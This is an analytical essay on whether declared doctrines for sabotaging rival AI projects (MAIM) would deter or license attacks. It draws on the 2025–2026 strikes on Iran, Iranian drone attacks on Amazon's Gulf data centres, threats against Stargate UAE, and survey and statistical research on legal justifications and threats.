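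The American red line for Iran changed in 2025. Presidents of both parties had said that Iran would not be allowed a nuclear weapon. In April Steve Witkoff, Donald Trump's envoy, suggested that Iran could keep enriching uranium to 3.67%, the limit in the 2015 agreement. He reversed himself the next day, and in May he called any enrichment a red line. Trump also gave Iran about 60 days to reach a deal, and Israel attacked on what he called day 61.

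By then Iran held more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, a level that no power station needs and that is close to weapons grade. American intelligence officials had told Congress in March that Iran was not building a weapon. As far as Washington's agencies knew, Iran had kept to the older red line, on building a weapon, but was far over the newer one, on enrichment. A laboratory that obeyed a published rule about autonomous research could end up in the same position if the state that announced the rule later decided that the size of the laboratory's data centre was the real danger.

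### The reasons given in June 2025

In its *Annex to the identical letters dated 17 June 2025* (2025), Israel's Mission to the UN accused Iran of "rapidly developing military nuclear capabilities". Israel's foreign minister, Gideon Saar, called the threat "existential and imminent", according to L'Orient Today, a Lebanese newspaper. Israel had more than a hundred targets on the first day, including missile factories, command posts and leading figures in the nuclear programme.

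In a later statement published by the United Nations, Israel argued that it had acted against an imminent threat, that it was already in an armed conflict with Iran, and that this was "the last window of opportunity" to stop an Iranian bomb. The second argument makes the first almost unnecessary, since a state already at war doesn't have to show that the next enemy attack is imminent. Advocates of sabotaging AI projects would need the third. Blum had used a version of it about Osirak, but he could point to a start-up date, which is much easier for other governments to check than the passing of a "window".

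The United States justified its strikes differently. Dorothy Shea, its chargé d'affaires at the UN, wrote in the US Mission to the UN's *Letter dated 27 June 2025* (2025) that American forces had struck nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan in collective self-defence of Israel. She cited Iran's hostile record since 1979 and argued that it would be "catastrophically dangerous" to assume that Iran would leave a nuclear weapon unused. She did not call the threat imminent.

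Collective self-defence requires that an ally be the victim of an armed attack. Israel had opened this round of fighting, so the American claim depended on treating it as part of one long conflict that Iran had begun decades earlier. If Israel's attack on 13 June was unlawful, helping Israel could not make the American attack lawful.

Shea's letter only partly matched earlier American declarations. She complained that Iran had refused to stop enriching uranium beyond the level needed for civilian power. This was close to Witkoff's position in April, but in May he had demanded a ban on all enrichment. She wrote that peaceful measures were exhausted but did not mention Trump's 60-day deadline. The deadline had been a bargaining threat, and his diplomats evidently saw no legal use for it.

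She did state a limit, writing that the action was "directed solely against the Iranian nuclear programme". Trump wanted a deal that would bring Iran prosperity if it gave up its nuclear ambitions, but this did not assure Iran that it would be safe if it complied. In the same letter, the United States reserved the right to act against future "threats of attacks" as well as attacks.

In a letter circulated by the United Nations (2025), Iran answered that the United States was trying to legitimise a doctrine of pre-emptive war that other states had repeatedly rejected. It cited the Security Council's 1981 resolution on the similar attack on Osirak. It also claimed that the International Court of Justice had consistently ruled against using force in anticipation of future threats. That claim goes too far, because in the Nicaragua case the Court expressly left open whether a state may lawfully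 respond to an imminent attack.

Governments objected much less than they had in 1981, when every member of the UN Security Council condemned the Osirak raid. The G7 leaders affirmed Israel's right to defend itself, and the Council adopted no resolution against the strikes. The BRICS group, which includes Russia, China and Iran, condemned them as a breach of international law. So did scholars who signed a petition on the Völkerrechtsblog, a German international-law blog, and found no legal basis for "preventive self-defense". Iran's uranium enriched to 60% probably explains more of the milder response than any doctrine does. The International Atomic Energy Agency had also found Iran in breach of its obligations the day before Israel attacked, whereas in 1981 it had taken Iraq's side.

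### The second attack

Israel's defence ministry called the attack of 28 February 2026 a "preemptive strike", according to *International Reactions to Military Strikes on Iran* in the American law journal Just Security. The United States' purpose was less clear. Shortly before the war, a commentator complained in The Brussels Times that Trump had given no convincing reason for striking at that time (*European silence on US-Iran tensions exposes cracks in UN Charter defence*).

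Article 51 requires states to report acts of self-defence to the Security Council immediately. The US Mission to the UN's *Letter dated 10 March 2026* (2026) came ten days into the war. In it, Ambassador Michael Waltz listed the aims of protecting American forces, allies, and shipping in the Strait of Hormuz. He said that since June 2025 Iran had greatly expanded its missile production to shield a revived nuclear programme. The stated purpose of the 2025 strikes, destroying enrichment plants, had a recognisable end point, but the 2026 aims do not. Waltz did not refer to any red line that Iran had crossed.

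He did refer to Shea's letter, writing that the new operations were "the latest stage in the ongoing international armed conflict" that she had reported in June. On this view the United States didn't need to show that an Iranian attack was imminent in February 2026, only that the war of 2025 had never ended. A legal justification for one limited strike thus became part of the justification for a much larger war, which is a kind of licensing effect. It differs from the effect of a declared doctrine because the United States gave the first justification after it had attacked. The letter also doesn't show that Trump would have held back without the argument. But a doctrine of repeated, limited sabotage would create the same opportunity, because after the first attack the announcing state could call every later one a continuation.

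Israel sent its own letter invoking Article 51 (Meletis, 2026, *The attack on Iran at the UN*). In April the State Department's legal adviser, Reed Rubinstein, replied to critics that the United States was "well within the recognised contours" of the law, and cited decades of Iranian aggression (Open Legal Blog Archive, 2026). A former State Department lawyer who had helped draft earlier letters of this kind dismissed the American letter in Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War*.

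Most international lawyers agreed with the critics. The Institute of International Law (2026) repeated its 2007 finding that preventive self-defence has no basis in law without an actual or "manifestly imminent" armed attack. *The Best Available Self-Defense* (2026), published on the international-law blog Opinio Juris, argues that if the American and Israeli strikes were an armed attack, Iran acquired the right of self-defence, and its first response against Israeli bases and American forces fell within Article 51. Likewise, a government that attacked a rival's AI laboratory on a weak legal claim would give that rival strong legal grounds to respond in self-defence.

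Governments criticised the strikes on Iran less severely than lawyers did. In Just Security's *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran*, Shany and Cohen, two Israeli law professors, call the difference a "momentous gap". They attribute part of it to friendship with the United States, dislike of Iran and Iran's own unlawful retaliation, but suspect that weakening faith in the rules also contributes. *Aggression, Plain and Simple*, a reply in Just Security, rejects that suspicion, arguing that most of the UN's 193 members still need the ban on force and that many condemned both sides.

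Europe's response supports each reading. According to *War over law*, published by the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, no European leader argued that the war was lawful, but many avoided saying who had broken the law. For an attacker, that evasion is nearly as good as approval. The legal claim persuaded hardly anyone, yet the strikes drew fairly little political backlash from America's allies. So a government might conclude that it needs powerful friends and an unpopular target more than a well-drafted doctrine.

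### Whether the line deterred Iran, delayed it or set the date

The threats did not deter Iran from enriching uranium. They may have deterred it from building a weapon, if its leaders wanted one, because it stopped at 60% enrichment for four years when it could have gone further. That restraint did not prevent the strikes. Iranian leaders could conclude either that they should have enriched less or that they should have built a weapon, and MAIM works only if a rival draws the first conclusion.

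The bombing delayed Iran's programme, but only briefly by the US government's own account. Waltz called the June 2025 strikes "crippling", yet cited Iran's efforts to rebuild as a reason for attacking again eight months later. Unless he was wrong about the rebuilding, in which case the second attack rested partly on a mistake, the first attack had neither ended the programme nor frightened Iran into ending it.

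Israel's attack came suspiciously soon after the 60-day deadline. The deadline probably helped make the timing politically acceptable, since by day 61 Trump could say that Iran had had its chance, but it did not produce the decision to attack. Netanyahu said on the first day of the attack that he had ordered preparations in November 2024 and had at first intended to strike in April. Israel had by then badly damaged Iran's air defences and its Lebanese ally Hezbollah, and it feared that both would recover. In 2002, planning for the Iraq war also came before the public argument for it.

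The war that began in February 2026 has not settled the matter either. Yeni Şafak's *Iran and US exchange messages via Qatar and Pakistan, envoy says* reports that Pakistan brokered a memorandum of understanding in June, which collapsed over disagreements that included shipping in the Strait of Hormuz. In November, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araqchi, still listed keeping enriched uranium in the country among Iran's red lines, according to The Korea Times' *Araqchi says Iran wants diplomacy to end war; Trump says terms unacceptable* (2026). He also wanted a guarantee against further war. The earlier threats lacked that assurance, and it is harder to give after two attacks during or soon after negotiations.

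A supporter of MAIM can fairly answer that Iran still has no known nuclear weapon, and that Hendrycks and Khoja need deterrence to hold only for some years, until verification can replace it. But MAIM is supposed to be mutual, and the United States could bomb Iran without fearing nuclear retaliation, while Iran had no comparable ability to disable an American programme. The Iranian case, in which a much stronger state dealt with a weaker one through two decades of threats, sabotage, agreements and war, is at best a guide to how a sabotage doctrine might work against a country without nuclear weapons.

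### The damage to Amazon's data centres

Iran began striking Amazon's facilities on 1 March, the day after the American and Israeli attack, using cheap one-way Shahed 136 drones. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Help Net Security, 2026) quotes Amazon's statement that two direct hits in the United Arab Emirates and a near miss in Bahrain caused structural damage, power loss and water damage from firefighting.

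Amazon divides each cloud region into "availability zones", clusters of data centres far enough apart that a fire or power cut in one should not stop the others. The zones in a region lie within 100 kilometres of one another, and their guards and fences are meant to keep out intruders, not drones, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2026). *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* (Abuwasel, 2026) reports that the first strikes badly impaired two of the three zones in the Emirates and one in Bahrain. The design was meant for separate accidents and could not cope with several hits at once.

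The effects on ordinary users were uneven. *The world's internet infrastructure is under threat* (Inverarity, 2026) lists failures in phone and mobile banking at two large Emirati banks and disruption at two payment firms. Careem, the region's main taxi and delivery service, fully restored service within 48 hours.

Disruption to a second Bahraini zone in April took Amazon's whole Bahrain region offline, which supports the earlier, thinly sourced report that an Iranian strike had hit Amazon there. On 15 September Amazon announced that it could not recover anything stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the three Emirati zones. According to *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*, a Reuters report in The Times of Israel, the company had exhausted every option, but most customers had moved their work elsewhere in time.

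The Gulf strikes are useful evidence about sabotage whatever Iran's motive. A few drones put expensive computing out of action for more than six months, longer than many critics of MAIM think the effects of a maiming attack would last. But the customers who lost data had kept no copy elsewhere. An AI developer that stored its model in two countries would keep the model after such a strike, though it would lose chips, buildings and time.

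Within months of an attack, the Emirati government began considering whether to spread out the Stargate project, a giant AI campus planned with OpenAI and other American firms, and to put some of it underground, with blast-resistant concrete and interceptors against drones and missiles. BolNews' *AWS says It can't restore cloud services in Bahrain, UAE* relays this from Reuters, which cited people familiar with the plans. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that frontier data centres are too large and hot to bury easily, and they advise states not to harden them in ways that look like escalation. The Emirati case matters for MAIM because the country had innocent reasons to harden its sites.

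### Iran's reasons

The Revolutionary Guards, Iran's most powerful military force, claimed responsibility and cited the data centres' support for American military and intelligence networks. Reports differ on the exact purpose. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* quotes state television as saying that it was "to identify" the centres' role in supporting the enemy, while The Intercept (2026) reports that it was to *highlight* that role. An attacker must establish that a building is a military target before hitting it, so an attack meant to find out would be unlawful by its own stated purpose, whereas one meant to expose a known military use might be lawful if that use was real.

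Nobody has shown publicly that American forces were using the Gulf data centres that Iran struck. The Pentagon buys cloud services from Amazon, but its rules generally require its data to stay in the United States or on its own premises unless an official authorises otherwise. Some scholars think American forces would more probably have used Gulf sites to run AI systems, which respond more slowly from a distance, than to store files. RUSI considers it highly unlikely that Iran knew either way. Its analysts suggest other motives, such as frightening investors away from the Gulf, hurting the American companies that drive the US stock market, and making ordinary people feel the effects of the war.

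About a week before the war, Iran wrote to the UN that if anyone attacked it, "all bases, facilities, and assets of the hostile force in the region" would be legitimate targets under Article 51, according to Eghtesad Online (2026), an Iranian news site. In form, this warning is closer to a declared doctrine than anything Washington published about Iran in 2026, because it states a trigger, a class of targets and a legal reason. The trigger was precise, and the United States and Israel met it. But "assets of the hostile force" most naturally means military property, and in the first days of the war Iran stretched the phrase to cover a retailer's data centres. It did so without amending the warning, and no court was in a position to object.

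Iran's UN ambassador, Amir Saeid Iravani, made its legal claim against the Gulf states themselves in letters that Eghtesad Online summarised in March. He relied on the General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression, which covers a state that lets another use its territory to attack a third. Bahrain and the Emirates host American bases, so the argument is at least intelligible. But it addresses only whether Iran could lawfully use force against those countries, not which buildings it could lawfully hit.

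That second question depends on the law of armed conflict. A lawful target must contribute to military action, and destroying it must bring a definite military advantage at the time. If in doubt, the attacker must presume that the target is civilian. The scholars conclude that the strikes were unlawful unless the data centres were in military use or almost certain to be later, and that public information is not enough for a firm verdict. Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) warns that such attacks risk being indiscriminate.

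They hold that a data centre is a lawful target only if it supports military systems now or is intended to. Having trained a model before the fighting began is not enough. A state that bombed a laboratory to stop it finishing a general-purpose model would therefore have to show that a military use was planned, not just that it feared what the owner might do with the model.

| Attack | Line announced beforehand | Reason given afterwards | Match |
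|---|---|---|---|
| Israel on Iran, June 2025 | No enemy may build weapons of mass destruction | Self-defence in an ongoing conflict; last chance to stop a bomb | Close |
| United States on Iran, June 2025 | No weapon, then no enrichment; 60 days for a deal | Collective self-defence of Israel; enrichment beyond civilian needs | Partial; the deadline disappears |
| United States on Iran, February 2026 | No clear trigger | The same conflict continuing; missiles, shipping, allies and the nuclear programme | Little to compare |
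| Iran on Amazon's sites, March 2026 | If attacked, the attacker's "assets" in the region | The sites' support for the enemy's forces | Trigger met; targets stretched |

### The target list and the Stargate threat

On 11 March Tasnim, a news agency close to the Revolutionary Guards, published a list of dozens of sites in the region belonging to Microsoft, Google and others, under the label "Enemy Technology Infrastructure". Amazon's data centres had been hit ten days earlier. The list served as a warning to the other companies, but they could get off it only by leaving the region.

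About three weeks later the Guards named 18 technology companies as legitimate targets, according to *Iran directly threatens Stargate UAE* (2026) in the data-centre trade publication w.media. The list included Cisco, Oracle, Nvidia and the Emirati firm G42, which are all partners in the Stargate campus, a one-gigawatt cluster whose first section was due to open in 2026. On 3 April a Guards spokesman, Ebrahim Zolfaghari, released a video showing satellite images of the site. Iran threatened to retaliate if the United States carried out its threats against Iran's power plants, Tarre (2026) reports in *Iran threat puts Stargate UAE data centre in focus*. According to TechSpot, the retaliation would be the "complete and utter annihilation" of energy and computing facilities belonging to Israel and to companies with American shareholders.

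Small Wars Journal's *Iran's Stargate Threat* (2026) treats the video as targeting doctrine, arguing that Iran was not bluffing because it had already bombed data centres. Iran did not carry out the threat, as Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* confirms. A ceasefire began within a week of the video, so it is hard to tell whether the threat influenced Washington. The threat was at least well designed, since it named an act that the United States could easily avoid and a loss that American companies would feel, and it implied that Stargate was safe unless the United States acted. Its purpose was to deter an attack on Iran, which makes it more like ordinary retaliation than like MAIM.

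As the war went on, Iran's stated reasons for striking data centres had less to do with the data centres themselves. On 21 July the Guards said they had destroyed Amazon's main data infrastructure in Bahrain with cruise missiles, though *Iran’s IRGC claims missile strike on Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain* (Altawell, 2026) notes that nobody could independently verify this. Amazon's Bahraini region had been offline since April. *Continúan ataques de Irán a bases estadunidenses*, a Mexican report in Cuarto Poder, quotes the Guards describing the strike as a response to an American attack on facilities under construction at Darkhovin, where Iran is building a nuclear power station. In March Iran had cited what the data centres did, but by July it was citing US action elsewhere, which is the reasoning of an armed reprisal.

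### How far the data-centre strikes bear on AI sabotage

Iran hit the Gulf data centres during a war that others had started, and justified the attacks by the buildings' supposed role in that war. It never complained that anyone was training a dangerous model in them. Zolfaghari defined the targets by who owned their shares, so a data centre storing payroll records would have qualified as much as a laboratory close to superintelligence. Iran also has no leading AI project to protect. The episode therefore can't show whether a threat of sabotage would make a rival slow down, or whether a state would attack in peacetime to stop one.

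A government may need little evidence to call a data centre military, and the American and Israeli view of mixed-use buildings makes this easier. Both governments hold that once part of an indivisible building serves an enemy's forces, the whole building is a military objective, and an attacker need not weigh the damage to the civilian parts. The International Committee of the Red Cross disagrees and would count damage to the civilian servers. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle share the Pentagon's main cloud contract, so the American reading would let an enemy treat any of their data centres that did military work as a target in full, including other customers' machines.

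## What surveys and statistical studies show

Most international lawyers rejected the American and Israeli legal case for attacking Iran in 2026, yet the attack did little damage to either government's standing with its allies. Either legal arguments hardly matter, or the reaction would have been harsher without them. One war isn't enough to tell which, because nobody can observe the same war without the legal arguments. Survey experiments allow a similar comparison on a small scale. Researchers write accounts of an attack that differ only in the legal claim, give each to a random share of respondents, and compare the answers. Statistical studies of past threats and attacks lack that control, but they cover many more cases than historians can examine closely.

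### Hearing "lawful" and hearing "unlawful"

In September 2013, political scientists Sarah Kreps and Geoffrey Wallace ran a survey experiment on American drone strikes with about 2,000 American adults. They write in OpenGlobalRights' *International law and US public support for drone strikes* that polls at the time showed steady support for the strikes, which criticism, legal or otherwise, hardly seemed to affect. Their experiment tested the competing arguments on respondents. The government argued that drones disrupted terrorist networks and complied with international law, while international organisations and campaign groups argued that the strikes created more terrorists than they killed and broke legal commitments.

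Kreps and Wallace conclude in *International law, military effectiveness, and public support for drone strikes* (2016) that legal criticism can shift opinion even on an important security programme. According to Peace Science Digest's summary of the study, *International Influence on U.S. Public Support for Drone Strikes*, respondents reacted more to international organisations citing legal principles than to their own government calling drones legal and effective. A government that declares a sabotage doctrine makes the less persuasive kind of argument and gives its critics an occasion to respond with the more persuasive kind.

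That is some evidence against a strong licensing effect among voters, but the gap may partly reflect what respondents already assumed. Kreps argues on Good Authority, a political science site, that ordinary drone polls build in the government's assumptions, because they ask about "suspected terrorists" and leave out whether anyone legally authorised the strikes. In a separate experiment, she varied the strikes' compliance with the laws of war and their legal authority, with three versions of each. If most people already assume their government acts lawfully, hearing it say so has little effect. Few people have any assumptions about sabotaging AI laboratories, so an official legal claim might influence opinion more there.

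Kreps and Wallace's sample was also too small to detect small effects. Even if they had divided 2,000 people into just two groups, they could have reliably detected only differences of about six percentage points or more. They compared several messages, which raised that threshold. They could easily have missed a three-point rise in support caused by a government's legal claim.

Hanchett (2022), in *International approval shapes public perceptions of drone warfare*, reports a Cornell University survey in which drone strikes gained support and legitimacy when an organisation such as the United Nations approved them. France submits its strikes for such approval, while the United States typically doesn't. China and the United States can each veto Security Council resolutions, so no doctrine aimed at either country could gain the Council's approval.

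Respondents may not have been reacting to the law. openDemocracy's *When it comes to drones, do Americans really care about international law?* praises the Kreps and Wallace findings but objects that they don't explain why Americans care about international law, or whether they would still support drones when offered other options. A Just Security review of the drone experiments suggests that civilian casualties may explain much of the variation in support. Critics who call a strike unlawful often mean that it killed bystanders, so a respondent may object to the deaths rather than the breach. Dill and a co-author, studying American respondents, separate three reasons for backing force: that it works, that it respects individual rights, or that it meets the demands of international law. If casualties explain most of the effect, calling an attack on a training run unlawful when it killed no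 one would reduce support for it much less than the drone results imply.

### Legal opinion on the Iran strikes

Researchers seem so far to have published only polls on the Iran strikes, which would have been a good subject for a new experiment. The University of Maryland asked Americans in its Critical Issues Poll whether the war that began on 28 February 2026 was legal.

| Respondents | Legal under US law | Illegal under US law | Legal under international law | Illegal under international law |
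|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 55% | 10% | 45% | 12% |
| Democrats | 7% | 66% | 4% | 61% |
| Independents | 16% | 49% | 10% | 49% |
| All | 25% | 40% | 19% | 39% |

The US government had told the Security Council that it was acting in self-defence, but only about one American in five thought the war was legal under international law. The split between the parties is far larger than any effect a legal argument is likely to have. Most respondents had probably not read Ambassador Waltz's letter, and many may have judged the law by whether they liked the war or the president. If so, a declared doctrine would mainly give existing supporters something to cite. The people it could still persuade are the 40% who didn't know whether the war was legal under international law.

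Americans also consider whether their own constitution permits an attack. *Majority of Americans Say Congress' Approval Needed for US Strikes in Iran*, from the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, reports that half of those polled supported strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities, but most thought the president needed Congress's approval. Among Republicans, only 34% thought approval was needed, while 47% thought it preferable but unnecessary. Relying on Article 51 of the UN Charter would not meet this objection, but a vote by Congress for the doctrine might. The vote would also bind the president more tightly to the doctrine's terms.

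### Whether voters hold leaders to their threats

Fearon's theory that leaders can tie their hands depends on voters punishing a leader who makes a threat and then backs down, a punishment political scientists call an audience cost. Michael Tomz tested for it with experiments inside opinion surveys. In his basic scenario, a foreign country invades its neighbour. Some respondents read that the president stayed out from the start, and others that he threatened to use force and then did nothing. *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz 2007) reports that the president who made the empty threat lost more approval under a wide range of conditions, and that the loss was larger when the crisis had escalated further before he backed down.

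A leader who has already issued a threat must choose between backing down and attacking. Trager and Vavreck, in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, point out that Tomz did not compare the political damage from backing down with the damage from going to war. They ran two large experiments on representative samples to measure presidential approval after every outcome, including war. Another experiment, summarised in *Two Types of Audience Costs?*, found that voters penalise leaders for inconsistency and also for threatening force in the first place.

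Suppose, using invented numbers, that 60% approve of a president who never made a threat and stayed out, 45% of one who made a threat and backed down, and 50% of one who made a threat and attacked. Tomz's comparison, between staying out and backing down, gives an audience cost of 15 points. But the president loses 10 of those points for belligerence even if he attacks, so only the other 5 give him a reason to carry out the threat. If approval after an attack were 40%, he would do better to back down, though the measured audience cost would still be 15 points. The commitment trap could therefore be weaker than a large measured audience cost suggests.

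A doctrine also assures rivals that they will not be attacked if they stay within its limits, and voters might punish a leader who breaks that assurance. *Commitment and Consistency in Audience Costs Theory* describes an experiment on presidents who promise to stay out of a conflict and then join it. Voters punished these presidents, as they should if they care about consistency, but less severely than presidents who made empty threats, partly because they were readier to accept new information as an excuse for acting. This is a problem for a sabotage doctrine because rivals hold back only if they trust the assurance, and voters seem to enforce it less than the threat. A president who attacked a laboratory that had stayed within the limits would almost certainly cite new intelligence.

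Voters may enforce neither promise if they already have strong views on the policy. Chaudoin (2012) tested this with trade agreements. Respondents who already favoured or opposed free trade reacted only mildly to news that their leader had broken an agreement, while those with no opinion cared much more. Sabotaging a foreign AI project is a new idea to most people, so a doctrine might constrain a leader quite well at first. It would constrain the leader less if the issue came to divide Republicans and Democrats as the Iran war has.

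All these studies measure public attitudes. According to *The Foundations of Domestic Audience Costs* (Tomz 2009), audience costs also depend on leaders expecting public disapproval and on political institutions that let voters act on it. The American findings are therefore a poor guide to how far a published doctrine would bind the Chinese leadership, which doesn't face competitive national elections.

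### How often threats work

If a doctrine is meant to restrain a rival, the rival's response matters more than the voters'. *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011) covers 210 cases in which one state told another to change something and threatened military force if it refused. The target complied in full in 87 cases, or 41.4%. The paper also compares the success rates of different kinds of threat.

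| Kind of threat | Cases | Full compliance |
|---|---|---|
| From a democracy | 65 | 40.0% |
| From any other government | 145 | 42.1% |
| With a show of force, such as mobilising troops | 162 | 50.0% |
| Without one | 48 | 12.5% |
| From a nuclear power to a state without the bomb | 33 | 18.2% |
| Without that nuclear advantage | 177 | 45.8% |
| From the state with the larger military budget | 163 | 36.2% |
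| From the state with the smaller one | 47 | 59.6% |

If audience costs made threats more believable, democracies' threats should succeed more often, but in this sample they don't. The sample is too small to rule out a modest advantage, since the true difference could be anywhere from roughly 16 points against democracies to 12 points in their favour. A show of force makes a much larger difference. Sechser therefore doubts that public commitments work better than costly moves such as mobilisation. However, governments may mobilise troops mainly when they are serious, in which case the target could be responding to their seriousness however they show it. A government relying on covert sabotage cannot openly show force in this way.

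The weak results for powerful states are surprising. Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann find in their chapter *Standoffs* that even nuclear-armed states have no more success with such threats than other states. Sechser's explanation is that a strong challenger gives its target more reason to stand firm, because a state that yields once can expect further demands. A Chinese government asked to stop one line of AI research might likewise expect to be asked to stop others. Another explanation is selection, since targets willing to give in to a much stronger state often do so before it issues an ultimatum, which leaves the more stubborn targets in the data. For the same reason, the 41.4% success rate is not the chance that issuing a threat will work.

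Most declared doctrines would fall outside these data. Sechser counts only demands to change something that already exists, because threats meant to prevent an act are thought to work differently and probably better. He leaves out Zhou Enlai's 1950 warning to the United States not to cross into North Korea, which was much like a declared red line, because American troops had not yet crossed. American forces crossed anyway, and China entered the war. Sechser would also exclude "Do not start fully automated AI research" but would count "Shut down the automated research you are running." A rival whose laboratories had automated their work gradually might hear the second demand when the announcing state thought it was making the first.

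Sechser's data also include threats that may have been insincere. He notes that Austria's leaders made harsh demands on Serbia in July 1914 because they hoped for a refusal that would justify a war, and that some scholars think the United States meant to invade Iraq in 2003 whatever Saddam Hussein replied. A government could similarly threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project over something the rival was bound to do, in order to justify an attack. Sechser doesn't try to judge sincerity with hindsight, so his data can't show how often threats are insincere.

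Only 20 of the 242 pairings of challenger and target, about 8%, are between major powers. The best-known is the United States and the Soviet Union during the Cuban missile crisis. A threat between the United States and China over AI would belong to this group.

### When states attack weapons programmes

Attacks on nuclear programmes are rarer than threats. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, counts more than a dozen cases since 1941 in which nuclear facilities or materials were targeted in a state without nuclear weapons. Some happened during wars, as when Allied forces attacked the heavy-water plant at Vemork in occupied Norway.

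Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, collected every case from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. They found that states were more likely to do so if they had fought the other state before, if the other state was highly autocratic, or if the two had divergent foreign policy interests. They found little evidence that fear of retaliation or international condemnation held states back.

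If condemnation rarely stops an attack, a doctrine that reduced condemnation would lead to few extra attacks. In the earlier example of the ten alarms, this means that a badly frightened government already faces almost no political penalty for attacking. The finding is evidence against a large licensing effect, but Fuhrmann and Kreps studied strikes and serious plans together, and a doctrine might matter most in the step from a plan to a strike. Counting the two as the same kind of event can miss restraint such as the American decision not to attack China in 1964.

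The size of the effects is also uncertain. In one of the main models, the coefficient on past violent conflict, which measures how strongly it predicts an attack or a plan for one, is 2.845 with a standard error of 1.006. The true figure could plausibly lie between about 0.9 and 4.8. Researchers reran the analysis in 2020 with Fuhrmann and Kreps's data and code and got the same result. That rules out a mistake in the arithmetic but adds no new cases. The data stop before Israel's raid on Syria, Stuxnet and the strikes on Iran.

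If the same pattern held for AI, an American attack on a Chinese project would be more likely than the reverse. The two countries fought in Korea and their interests diverge, but only China is an autocracy. Delaney's estimates for IAPS treated China as the saboteur. The pattern may not hold for AI, though, because the targets Fuhrmann counts had no nuclear weapons, and fear of retaliation might be a much stronger deterrent to attacking a state that has them.

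These studies provide less evidence on whether attacks work. Kreps and Fuhrmann's *Attacking the Atom* takes up that question. It defines an attack as force intended to delay a country's acquisition of the bomb, a more modest aim than stopping it. Even measuring delay requires a guess about how fast the programme would otherwise have gone, and historians still dispute this in the case of Osirak.

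### Polls about attacking AI projects

Pollsters often ask about AI but almost never about attacking AI projects. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* reports that 61% of American adults oppose new data centres in their area, up 12 points since early 2026. Their opposition to a local data centre doesn't show whether they would support bombing someone else's. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) reports a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries on how far they approved of armies using AI, for instance to pick targets or jam enemy communications. American respondents agreed more strongly with statements about AI's risks (5.3 on a seven-point scale) than with statements about its benefits (4.6). These averages don't show whether people who are worried about AI would support sabotaging a dangerous project or would want a treaty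 instead.

For *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed 111 American national security practitioners, the kind of people who might one day draft a doctrine, between April and July 2026. Of these, 87% had worked for the US government. The respondents were not a random sample, and the survey was supported by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI. The red lines they considered were limits on how AI is used, such as a ban on AI systems starting military action that could escalate between states, which 70% supported. Respondents split evenly on whether reliable warning signs would precede human-level AI, with 39% confident and 39% sceptical. Many of the people enforcing a trigger tied to the approach of AGI would therefore consider it unreliable.

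Two very small experiments asked about an attack. *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes one with 42 readers, about half of whom imagined being the American president. In the scenario, China's AI had begun improving itself, no more intelligence reports were coming, and every adviser recommended an immediate strike. Of the roughly 21 people who read it, 38% ordered the strike. With a group that small, the true figure for similar readers could be anywhere from 20% to 60%. Those who read the scenario also thought future US–Chinese cooperation was more likely, putting the chance of mutual inspections at 28%, against 23% for the rest.

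*Mikko's Shortform* describes a similar scenario, shown to Americans in one of two studies of about 40 people each. In this one, 90% of conservatives and 20% of liberals ordered the strike, and the scenario did not significantly change attitudes to cooperation. The gap between the two groups is large enough to be real even in so small a sample, and resembles the one over Iran. Neither scenario included a legal reason for the strike or a prior warning to China.

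### The comparison nobody has made

No published experiment appears to compare a legal rationale announced before an attack with the same rationale given afterwards. In a simple test, all respondents would read that their government had disabled a foreign AI project. One group would read that it had announced nothing beforehand, a second that it had made a bare threat, a third that it had made the threat with a legal reason, and a fourth that it had given the reason only after the attack. Half of each group would read that the rival had crossed the stated or implied line, and half that it had not. If support fell sharply when the attacker broke its own published limits, that would be evidence that a doctrine restrains the state that announces it. If announcing the reason early raised support even for attacks on a compliant rival, that would be evidence that a doctrine gives licence to attack.

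The design has eight groups. Detecting a five-point difference between any two of them would take about 1,600 people in each, or nearly 13,000 in all, more than six times as many as Kreps and Wallace had. A survey of officials would be more informative per person, but a sample the size of Tkeshelashvili and colleagues', 111 people, split into two groups would reliably show only differences of about 27 points or more.

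Even the larger survey would test only some of a doctrine's effects. Respondents would read about the announcement and the attack within a minute, whereas a real doctrine would have years to attract critics and imitators, and for people to settle on how to interpret it. The review in Just Security also warns that people may respond differently to a hypothetical strike than to news of a real one. Most experiments so far have used American respondents, who would be judging an attack by their own government rather than one on their own country.

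## War games and formal models of the AI race

Players in a war game spend hours acting as officials in a crisis, arguing with colleagues and facing the results of their moves. Survey respondents, by contrast, judge an attack alone in about a minute, and no rival responds to their choices. Formal models have no participants and calculate what a government would do if it valued each outcome as the modeller assumes. Both war games and formal models can be used to study a race for advanced AI directly, which historical research can't yet do. Their drawback is that the designer decides how dangerous the rival's project is and how well sabotage works.

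### What players do when a rival pulls ahead

RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) introduces Breakwater, a game about attacks on a competitor's AI industry. Its designers want to learn when competitors would turn to cyberattack or military force, how beliefs about the speed and course of AI development affect the risks they take, and what makes the competition more or less stable. RAND describes the results so far as "initial observations and hypotheses" from early plays, so they can suggest what to test but are not conclusive.

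None of the three questions mentions a declared line or a legal justification, though an announcement could be one of the steadying factors. The paper also names two motives for an attack: to secure a lead and to keep the other side from reaching AGI first. A doctrine based on self-defence could at most justify the second. It would be useful to know whether players in the middle of a race can tell the two motives apart.

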